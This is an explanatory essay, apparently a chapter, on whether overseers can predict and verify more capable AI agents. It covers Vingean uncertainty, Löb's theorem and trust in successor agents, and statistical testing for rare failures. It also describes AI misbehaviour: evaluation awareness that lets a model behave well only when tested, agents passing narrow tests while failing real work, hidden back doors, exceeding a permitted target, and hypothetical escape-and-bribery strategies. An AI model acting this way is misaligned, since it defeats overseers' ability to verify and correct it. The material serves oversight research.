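Treating the moves as independent is a simplification. Regan and Haworth make the same assumption in their statistical model, and note that a real player's consecutive moves often belong to one plan. An observer will get several moves in a row right or wrong depending on whether they have understood that plan. Long runs of correct forecasts are therefore probably more common than the calculation suggests, though a run of 40 is still unlikely.

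### More certain of the result than of the moves

The result of a chess game can be much easier to forecast than its moves. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, lists the engine Stockfish 16 at 3544 and puts world-championship calibre at 2800. By the Elo formula, Stockfish should score 98.6% against such a player, counting a draw as half a point. The figure is rough because engines get their ratings mostly by playing one another, but Stockfish is still the clear favourite.

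*Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure what a more skilled agent will do but confident of the outcome it will bring about. LessWrong explains it with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. In each position, an observer writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer assigns the same probabilities to either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

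For example, suppose there are two moves, exactly one of which wins. The observer thinks the first move wins with 70% probability, and cannot calculate further. Deep Blue can, and will play whichever move wins. The observer therefore expects Deep Blue to play the first move with 70% probability and the second with 30%, but to win with nearly 100%. RandomBlue also plays the first move with 70% probability, but it chooses independently of which move wins, so its chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Its chance of making ten such choices correctly in a row is about 0.4%.

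The rules of chess determine which move wins. The observer is unsure only because working it out would take too much computation. With unlimited computing power, the observer would know the winning move and therefore Deep Blue's move.

If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the move is probably better than it looked, whereas an equally unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably just bad. Similarly, when a code reviewer finds a strange line written by a much better programmer, the line is less likely to be a mistake. It could still be a back door, which would look just as strange.

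Chess also has far fewer results than moves. A typical position allows 30 to 40 legal moves, but a game can end only in a win, a draw or a loss. A strong player adapts to whatever the opponent does, so very different games end the same way, much as Ashby's regulator turned nine disturbances into three outcomes. Unlike a room's temperature, a chess result is predictable because one player is working towards it.

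### What a forecast of success requires

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written the rule it used to choose moves. If they had reversed that rule, so that it preferred the moves it had avoided, it would have been just as skilled at losing, and the same confidence in its skill would have led them to predict a loss. People who did not set an agent's goal have to infer it from the agent's behaviour, which is much less certain.

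Observers also need to know the possible outcomes. A task like "make the company profitable" has no short list of results. Yampolskiy notes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and argues that the great majority are unsafe, mostly because of side effects. An observer may correctly predict that the agent will make the company profitable without knowing whether it will do so by renegotiating the rent or by dismissing the safety inspectors.

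Confidence in the agent's skill also needs evidence, and experts can interpret that evidence differently. Regan describes two conflicting forecasts from around 1990, both in papers Murray Campbell co-wrote. In one, the chess programmer Hans Berliner and his colleagues concluded that searching more moves ahead, without more chess knowledge, would not produce a world-class player in the foreseeable future. In the other, the team behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, forecast that deeper search would bring a rating of 3400. Regan places Deep Blue somewhere between the two forecasts. Match results gave little evidence, since each major version of a chess machine played at most about a dozen tournament-standard games against people. Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997. It lost their 1996 match 4 to 2, so anyone who predicted a win that year because it was built to win was wrong.

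A correct forecast that an agent will succeed may be of no use to its overseer, and it is good news only if the overseer wants the agent to succeed. Kasparov, for example, would have gained little from knowing that Deep Blue was going to beat him.

Suppose the coding agent's goal is to get its route planner through the company's tests. The more skilled the agent is, the more confident the reviewer can be that the planner will pass. That forecast is enough only if the tests cover everything the company cares about. If they don't, more skill only makes the agent better at finding a program that passes the tests but still leaves the vans stranded on real roads.

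### Strategies that the observer would not recognise

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if an observer cannot think of all the strategies it might use. Often the observer would understand a strategy they had missed once somebody described it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* also defines a strong form, in which the agent relies on facts the observer doesn't know, so the observer would not recognise the strategy as good even when shown it.

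For example, an 11th-century household that wanted a cooler home would immediately understand the idea of bringing water from the river and running it over nearby surfaces. They would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work.

Strong uncontainability is a problem for verification as well as prediction, since a reviewer may have the whole plan and still be unable to judge it. But the example assumes that nobody explains the machine or turns it on. If somebody turned it on, the household would soon feel the cool air but would not learn what the refrigerant does when it leaks. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons for cooling around 1930, and chemists didn't work out until 1974 that these gases destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. A test run can show that a strategy achieves its goal long before anyone understands its other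 effects.

Whether an agent is strongly uncontainable depends on the domain. LessWrong's *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which people can play perfectly, so no agent can surprise them with a better strategy on the board. But the computer running the game is part of the real world. In a hypothetical from Arbital, a tic-tac-toe program turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

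An agent that is less capable than people overall can still surprise them with its strategy, because it may search among options that people rarely consider. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour fit this description.

People disagree about how much of the world is like the air conditioner. Arbital's arguments, which Yampolskiy quotes, depend mainly on how well people understand a domain. Human psychology is complicated, and earlier discoveries about how to exploit it often surprised people, so an agent may well find more. People understand chemistry much better, and even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Software is harder to classify because programming languages have exact rules, yet people keep discovering new ways to attack programs written in them.

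### What remains predictable about stronger agents

Vinge made a stronger claim than the principle named after him. In 1993 he wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which superhuman intelligence would make events unknowable. Several replies in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) argue that his claim is far too strong.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that if nobody could know anything about a future with superintelligence, nobody would have a reason to try to steer towards a good one. He thought some predictions were fairly safe. A superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if several such agents competed, one could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that superintelligent agents would reshape the world to fit their values, so someone who knew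 those values could roughly forecast the outcome. Bostrom admitted that it might be hard to work out which arrangement of matter best satisfies a given value. His argument also assumes that the designers make no serious mistake in giving the agent its values, but much of an overseer's job is to find such mistakes.

Some forecasts don't require knowing the goal. LessWrong gives the example of a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electrical power efficiently, because that is useful for many purposes.

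The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that prediction requires only a reason to think some futures more likely than others, not certainty. People had such a reason before Bill Clinton beat Bob Dole in the 1996 US presidential election. Nielsen proposed ruling out futures by studying what no agent can do. Special relativity makes it very unlikely that any agent will send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Some computational problems provably take too long on any ordinary computer, however clever its programmer. Nielsen was less hopeful about forecasting social and political institutions, which people do badly even without superintelligence.

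The economist Robin Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison of people facing posthumans to goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can reason abstractly about minds in general, including those more capable than their own. Hanson expected the view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities" rather than stop at a wall.

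An overseer can apply Nielsen's method on a much smaller scale. If the coding agent's computer has no connection to the outside world, the reviewer can predict that the agent will not send the customer database to a competitor, whatever its goals or skill. The prediction could be wrong if the reviewer overlooked a possible connection, such as the radio built by a tic-tac-toe program.

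## Trusting a successor or an equal without simulating it

Suppose the coding agent designs its own replacement, and somebody must decide whether to install it. The replacement will write programs for years, for jobs that nobody has thought of yet. If it is the better programmer, then by Vinge's principle whoever approves it cannot predict exactly what it will write, so they must decide based on how it works. *Vingean reflection* means reasoning about how an agent works without being able to predict its exact actions. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents this as a problem for any AI system that improves itself and must rely on later versions far more intelligent than it is.

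Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the rule that statements about the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, such as "every" or "some". The rule allows "Every program the successor writes will leave the customer database intact" but not "On Tuesday the successor will sort the vans by postcode".

The usual model of a rational agent cannot represent this situation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that Bayesian decision theory assumes an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Such an agent could read its successor's code and immediately know everything the successor would do. Researchers therefore studied agents that use formal proofs, because one proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking each one. MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs.

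### An agent that acts only on proof

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with two parts. A clever but untrusted *suggester* proposes an action, along with a proof that the action is at least as good as a safe default, such as doing nothing. A simple *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it takes the default. The suggester has to prove

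$$EU(o,a) \ge EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o)),$$

where *o* is what the agent has observed, *a* is the proposed action, $\pi_{fb}(o)$ is the default and *EU* is expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probability.

This agent never does worse than the default, even if the suggester is dishonest, because every action it takes is either the default or provably no worse. This argument doesn't refer to any particular action, so it is the kind that Vingean reflection requires.

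Suppose the agent wants to install a replacement with the same design and a better suggester. It should be able to reuse the argument that everything the replacement does will be either the default or provably no worse, and therefore no worse. But the step from "provably no worse" to "no worse" assumes that whatever the replacement's proof system proves is true. People accept this easily because they believe the axioms, but the agent has to prove it in its own proof system, *T*.

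### Löb's theorem

If the replacement also uses *T*, the agent needs *T* to prove "if *T* proves *C*, then *C*" for every claim *C* that might come up. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 what happens if it can. With □*C* standing for "*T* proves *C*", Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box C \rightarrow C, \text{ then } T \vdash C.$$

If *T* can prove that its own proof of *C* would be reliable, then *T* can also prove *C*. The argument uses a self-referential sentence *L*: "If *T* proves *L*, then *C*."

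1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Checking a proof is mechanical, so *T* also proves that it proves *L*. Putting this together with *L*, *T* proves *C*.
2. *T* can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *C*".
3. By assumption, *T* proves "if *T* proves *C*, then *C*". Together with step 2, this gives a proof of "if *T* proves *L*, then *C*".
4. That statement is *L*, so *T* has now proved *L*.
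5. By step 1, *T* proves *C*.

The argument holds for any claim *C*, so if *T* proved itself reliable about every claim, it would prove every claim, including 0 = 1 and "this program is safe" for every program.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-modifying AI in 2013 and named it the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent that reasons in a consistent system *T* cannot use the general argument to approve a replacement that also reasons in *T*. Nor can it use the argument to approve a replacement that reasons in a stronger system, because a proof that the stronger system is reliable would also show that *T* is reliable. The obstacle applies even to an exact copy of the agent, so it does not depend on the replacement being more skilled.

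Even with the obstacle, an overseer can check proofs one at a time. It can follow a particular proof of *C* in *T* and accept *C* without relying on any general claim about *T*. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a rule of this kind for self-modifying programs, which requires a proof for every modification. The overseer then has to check every change, and the obstacle returns if a change replaces the proof checker.

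The problem extends beyond proof systems for arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from common assumptions about belief, such as that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent when they allow sentences that refer to themselves. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this.

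### The button that nobody presses

An agent that trusts its successor without proof can put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. Each day the agent can press it or leave everything unchanged until tomorrow. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a valid argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. The agent reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

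This is the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that uses only the standard axioms of set theory avoids it because the Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from proving that tomorrow's version is reliable, so it presses the button today. Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to escape the obstacle in 2013 by replacing proofs with probabilities, but Fallenstein found almost the same paradox in their system.

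### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair uses a sequence of proof systems. The first, *T*<sub>0</sub>, is standard set theory. *T*<sub>1</sub> adds axioms stating that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, *T*<sub>2</sub> adds the same for *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses *T*<sub>7</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>6</sub>, but the seventh successor uses *T*<sub>0</sub> and cannot approve another. Each successor has a weaker proof system than the last, though it may be more skilled.

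Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of true theories in which each one can prove that the next is reliable about a limited class of claims, so the replacements never have to stop. The class contains only claims that a computation would eventually refute if they were false. "The AI does not destroy the world up to time *t*, for any *t*" is such a claim, provided that a computer can simulate the world. "Somebody will eventually press the button" is not, because no amount of waiting refutes it. To fit ordinary goals into this form, Fallenstein and Soares give later rewards less weight, so that events far enough in the future hardly affect the total.

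They also apply their analysis to the *Gödel machine*, a design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The machine rewrites any part of its own code once it proves that rewriting is better than not rewriting. If it doesn't rewrite, it keeps using a proof system that it cannot prove consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the machine cannot rule out that its current version will approve the best possible action by luck. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

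Recent work mostly accepts weaker guarantees. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aims for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period rather than full certification. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) identifies a danger that a proof of unchanged goals would not rule out. If a system improves itself according to a proxy, such as the company's tests, its true performance can fall even though its goals stay the same.

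### Probabilities for computations nobody has run

People trust arithmetic without a proof that it is consistent, partly because it has never failed them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a formal reasoner that can learn trust in a similar way. The reasoner assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about what a program will output, and revises these probabilities each day while a slow process proves theorems one by one.

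The probabilities work like prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. The traders are all the strategies that a program can compute in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

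Suppose somebody lists programs that each take centuries to run but eventually stop. A trader could buy a share in "program *n* stops" whenever it costs less than 99 cents, and collect $1 once the proof arrives. To prevent endless profits, the share's price on day *n* must approach $1 as *n* grows. This holds however long the programs run, as long as the list can be written out quickly. Similarly, if there is no quick way to predict the digits of π, the price on day *n* of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. A logical inductor can therefore forecast that the programs will stop, and how often a digit will appear, without having time to run the computations.

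The algorithm that sets the prices combines more and more traders into one, with a budget for each, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, so it never gains more than $1 in total. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the traders must react continuously to prices, as the drivers did to the traffic forecast.

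Continuity also helps with diagonal targets, such as the earlier agent that causes harm whenever the forecast probability of harm is below 50%. If a logical inductor makes the forecast each day, its probability approaches 50% so closely that no fast trader can tell whether it will be above or below 50%. In the long run, the share of days with harm keeps returning to about half. The forecast has no bias that a trader could exploit, but it still doesn't help a reviewer.

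### Trust in one's own later beliefs

A logical inductor also learns to trust its future self. Roughly,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

If the reasoner learned that it would later consider a statement φ more than 95% likely, it would immediately consider φ at least about 95% likely, even if it had doubted φ before. Löb's theorem does not rule out this trust in its later self, because the trust is approximate and has exceptions. One exception is the statement "tomorrow's probability for this statement will be below 50%". If the reasoner learned today that tomorrow's probability would be exactly 50%, it could work out that the statement is false.

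The inductor also becomes confident that its own axioms lead to no contradiction in proofs up to any computable length limit, though it never becomes certain that this holds for proofs of every length. It can learn to trust axioms stronger than its own to the same limited extent, which an agent that relies only on proofs cannot do.

All these guarantees hold in the limit, so they don't guarantee anything about a particular day. If we replaced the first million days of a logical inductor's beliefs with nonsense, it would still satisfy the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can compute deadlines by which the probabilities of provable statements will have come close to 1. Such a program would let us determine whether any given statement has a proof, which no program can do in general. We would search for a proof while checking whether the statement's probability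 was still too low after its deadline. If the statement had no proof, its probability would settle below 1, so we would eventually find that it had missed a deadline.

The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to a reviewer who must approve the replacement by Friday. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and say the algorithm is not for practical use. The guarantee also covers only the inductor's own beliefs, so it doesn't cover a successor of a different design, or what a successor will do with accurate beliefs.

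*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of actions, so that one agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other when given the chance. The paper sketches proofs that certain agents trust their later selves in this sense. The easiest case is an agent that decides in advance how to respond to every possible situation, but then its later self makes no new decisions for it to trust.

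A more interesting theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time and knows only the rule by which its later self will choose. This setup satisfies the requirement of Vingean reflection, but the theorem's assumptions are strong. Each self-modification may change only one future response. The agent's estimate of the value of its later choice must also be at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. By contrast, the observer of Deep Blue in the previous section needed only to expect a win. Demski and colleagues hope that a modified form of logical induction will allow weaker assumptions, but they have not yet proved such a theorem.

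### Equals that ask the same oracle

Two equals face an extra difficulty, because each one's behaviour may depend on its forecast of the other. Wolpert's theorem rules out two distinguishable devices that are both infallible about each other, but designers can still build agents that predict each other well. *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, is an obvious starting point. But no computer can run it, so its explanations don't include a world that contains a second such predictor. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor call this "a pretty fundamental flaw" in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2015).

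In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) give all the agents access to an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. Agents can query it about how likely a program is to output 1, even if that program consults the same oracle. For example, a program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 50%, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, a probability at which the oracle may give either answer.

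With such an oracle, rational agents can treat each other as ordinary parts of the environment, and their choices match the equilibria of classical game theory. The oracle isn't quite as unrealistic as it sounds. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses oracles that a program can approximate with guesses that eventually settle, though nobody can compute when they have settled. Under the paper's conditions, players who learn about each other eventually reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. But every player must use the same oracle, an assumption the paper describes as hard to justify. Two companies that train their agents separately would have no reason to give them the same oracle.

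### Programs that read each other's code

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The problem changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. Early solutions used a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so renaming a variable in one copy was enough to end the cooperation.

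A sturdier program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. This seems circular when two such programs meet, but Löb's theorem resolves the problem. Let *C* be the claim that both cooperate. If *C* has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so *C* is true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if *C* is provable, then *C*". By Löb's theorem, it also proves *C*, and both programs cooperate. *Open technical problem* informally describes the theorem as being about prophecies that come true because agents believe them.

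This argument assumes the programs can search for proofs without limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for programs with limited memory and time. These programs still cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. They don't need matching code, and neither simulates the other.

Programs can also simulate each other if they have a way to stop. In a design by Caspar Oesterheld, a program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. If the opponent has the same design, the simulated program may start another simulation, and so on. At ε = 0.05, the chain averages 1/0.05 = 20 programs and has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding 100. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice,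 so both players cooperate.

An opponent that always defects meets cooperation only 5% of the time, so it averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. But the design doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program simulates the two others, it starts 1.9 new simulations on average, and about 95% of the time the process never ends. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) solves this by letting all the programs share a source of random numbers, so that they can stop together. The paper also shows that without shared randomness, programs that simulate each other cannot reach every outcome that programs can reach by comparing code.

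Agents built to predict each other can therefore do so, but this is little evidence that an overseer can predict a target that wasn't built for it. In these examples, the agents share an oracle, or can read each other's code and respond to it in a way that makes prediction possible. A coding agent based on a large neural network has readable parameters, but nobody knows how to turn them into a short proof that the agent will behave well, so a reviewer who required such a proof would always reject it. The agent also has no reason to make its choices depend on the reviewer's in a helpful way.

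## Forecasting behaviour from tests and past observations

A reviewer who cannot get a proof that the coding agent will behave well can still run it many times and count the failures. The reviewer doesn't need to be as complex as the agent to make this kind of statistical forecast. Legg's lower bound applies to a predictor that must eventually get every symbol right, whereas the reviewer is estimating a single number, the failure rate. The accuracy of that estimate depends mainly on the number of trials, whatever goes on inside the agent. Similarly, a pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen voters can usually estimate a candidate's support to within about three percentage points without understanding their reasons.

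The reviewer does have to recognise a failure when it happens, which is easy if the program crashes and hard if it contains a well-hidden back door. So although an agent's complexity doesn't in itself make the failure count inaccurate, a stronger agent can do so by producing failures that the reviewer misses.

### The rule of three

Tests of a good system often find no failures at all, which doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

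$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If customers use the agent a million times a day, the tests don't rule out 300 failures a day, though the true number could be much lower. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the reviewer would need 3 million clean tests, and for one failure a year about 1.1 billion.

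If the reviewer notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 600 a day.

An agent with a failure rate of 3/*n* passes all *n* tests about one time in twenty. This matters if the developers retrain the agent whenever it fails and then run the same number of tests again. Out of 20 versions that each fail 0.03% of the time, about one will pass 10,000 tests by luck, and the developers will release that version.

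The rule also helps in reading published results. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is a big improvement, but Astra's true rate could still be 3% if the test had 100 trials, or 0.3% if it had 1,000.

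### Failures that come in clusters

The derivation multiplies the chances of passing each test, which is valid only if the tests are independent. Ten thousand tests might be 100 programming jobs, each worded 100 ways. If the agent handles a job either in every wording or in none, the reviewer has in effect run 100 tests. The bound is then 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

Clustering matters after release too. An average of 300 failures a day could mean 300 unrelated mistakes every day, or about 110,000 on one day of the year when an unusual date causes the same error in every copy of the agent. A company with enough repair staff for the first case will not cope with the second.

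*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's average score can overstate its reliability. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all the variants in a family.

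The second figure doesn't follow from the first. A model that makes independent errors 3% of the time will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. If the same model's errors all fell in a few families, it could be perfect on nearly 97% of all families. The measures can be far apart for weaker models. In a comparison of twelve models from three companies, every model solved at least 98.5% of the families when one success in several attempts was enough, but their consistent scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

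Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the exam harder than a random sample of simple questions, so the reported percentages aren't failure rates for easy questions in general.

Most safety tests carry the opposite risk, that real use includes something the tests leave out. If the agent does a million jobs a day and 1% are of a kind that nobody tested, it could pass all 10,000 tests and still fail 10,000 jobs a day.

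### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Even when the tests match real use, a small sample will usually miss very rare failures. A test normally records only whether the model misbehaved. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring how likely it is to produce the bad behaviour, which the paper calls the query's *elicitation probability*. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe on a single try, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%.

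Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. A small test shows *Q*(100) and perhaps *Q*(1,000), and the developer wants to know *Q*(100,000) or more. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

when *n* is large, with constants *C* and *k* that depend on the model and the behaviour. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extrapolate.

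For example, if *Q*(100) is 10<sup>−8</sup> and *Q*(1,000) is 10<sup>−6</sup>, then ten times as many queries reduced the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If each further factor of ten does the same, it will be 4.5 at 10,000 queries and about 3.4 at 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 will then produce the bad behaviour about once in 2,400 tries, although the model would almost certainly have shown no bad behaviour in the original test. At a billion queries, the forecast would be about one in 12.

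The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across their broader comparison of sample sizes and models, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the most extreme ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on extremes. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer more likely to release the model.

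The method also worked on behaviour that no attacker was trying to cause. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, of the kind a business might write for a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In cases where no instructions in the small test made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18. A model's answers to such questions may also be poor evidence of what it does during a real task.

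Tiny risks can add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful behaviour, the chance that at least one will produce it is about 63%.

This method extracts much more information from a small sample than the rule of three does, but it also assumes that the few worst queries in the test follow the same smooth pattern as the much worse ones outside it. A back door triggered only by a secret phrase would break the pattern, since it would not show up in the ten highest probabilities in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have required running them all.

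### Inferring choices in a new setting

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an overseer can learn from an agent's past behaviour when the overseer knows how the new setting will differ from the old one. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of causes and effects, and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that this model is right about what each action does in the original setting. The overseer sees the situations, actions and results, but not the model. The agent is *weakly predictable* in the new setting if the overseer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if the overseer can rule out all but one.

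The running example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the original data, 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure. All of them do well on B, and half do well on A. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings every patient's blood pressure to that level.

Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond to B, apparently the obvious choice, because they never had this level. All of them might do well on B, or none might, so B's overall success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A's could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The AI might believe that B is up to 80 points better than A or up to 40 points worse. Two AIs with these opposite beliefs would have behaved identically on all the original patients.

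In this simple case, with *z* standing for the new condition, the observer can rule out A only if

$$P_B(z,\text{success}) - P_A(z,\text{success}) > 1 - P_A(z).$$

The left side is B's observed advantage, and the right side is the share of patients for whom the condition is new. Here the left side is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is much less than 0.6. If more than two-thirds of the original patients had had this level of blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the observer could have ruled out A.

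Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact. Whenever it fails, two internal models fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different actions. Neither greater intelligence nor data from a million more patients in the original setting would improve the observer's prediction.

The range depends on what else the observer knows. The table shows the bounds, in percentage points, that Bellot and colleagues calculate for the medical AI.

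| What the observer knows | B's advantage over A, as the AI sees it |
|---|---|
| The exact change, and that the AI is grounded | −40 to +80 |
| The exact change, but the AI's beliefs about the original setting may be slightly wrong | −55 to +88 |
| The exact change, but the AI pursues a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of real successes | −64 to +82 |
| Only that 90% of the new patients have this blood pressure, up from 40% | −55 to +100 |
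| Only that something about blood pressure has changed | −100 to +100 |

Bellot and colleagues prove that in the last case, past behaviour provides no information, for any agent and any data. The same happens if the observer knows nothing about how the agent's real goal relates to the measured one. An agent that ignores small differences in value is also harder to predict, because the observer can rule out an action only if the other is better by a clear margin.

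Watching the agent in several settings narrows the range of possible behaviour, provided that the agent is grounded in all of those settings. Knowing something about the causal structure also narrows it, for example knowing that a third measured variable explains the link between blood pressure and recovery.

The assumption of grounding is safer for more skilled agents, because they are more likely to be right about the effects of their actions. Deep Blue's skill similarly made its victory easier to forecast.

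### Agents that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is a serious problem for all these methods because an agent that recognises tests can behave well in them and differently elsewhere. If *z* in the last formula is the absence of a test, *P*(*z*) is zero during testing, and the observer can't rule out anything, however many tests the agent passes.

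Models have recognised tests for some time. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it, and told them it would prefer that they were honest about it. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

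In an update six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should interpret that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. OpenAI also clarified which tests it had built after training. This matters because a model may have learned to pass a test that resembles its training.

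The damage done by a recognition rate like 41.1% depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognised a random 41.1% of 10,000 clean tests and behaved well in those only because they were tests, the reviewer could discard them and keep about 5,900. The upper bound would rise only from 300 failures a day to about 510. But tests of serious misconduct are often the least realistic, since they have to offer the model an opportunity it rarely gets in ordinary work. If the model recognised all of these, the reviewer could have thousands of valid tests left but none of serious misconduct.

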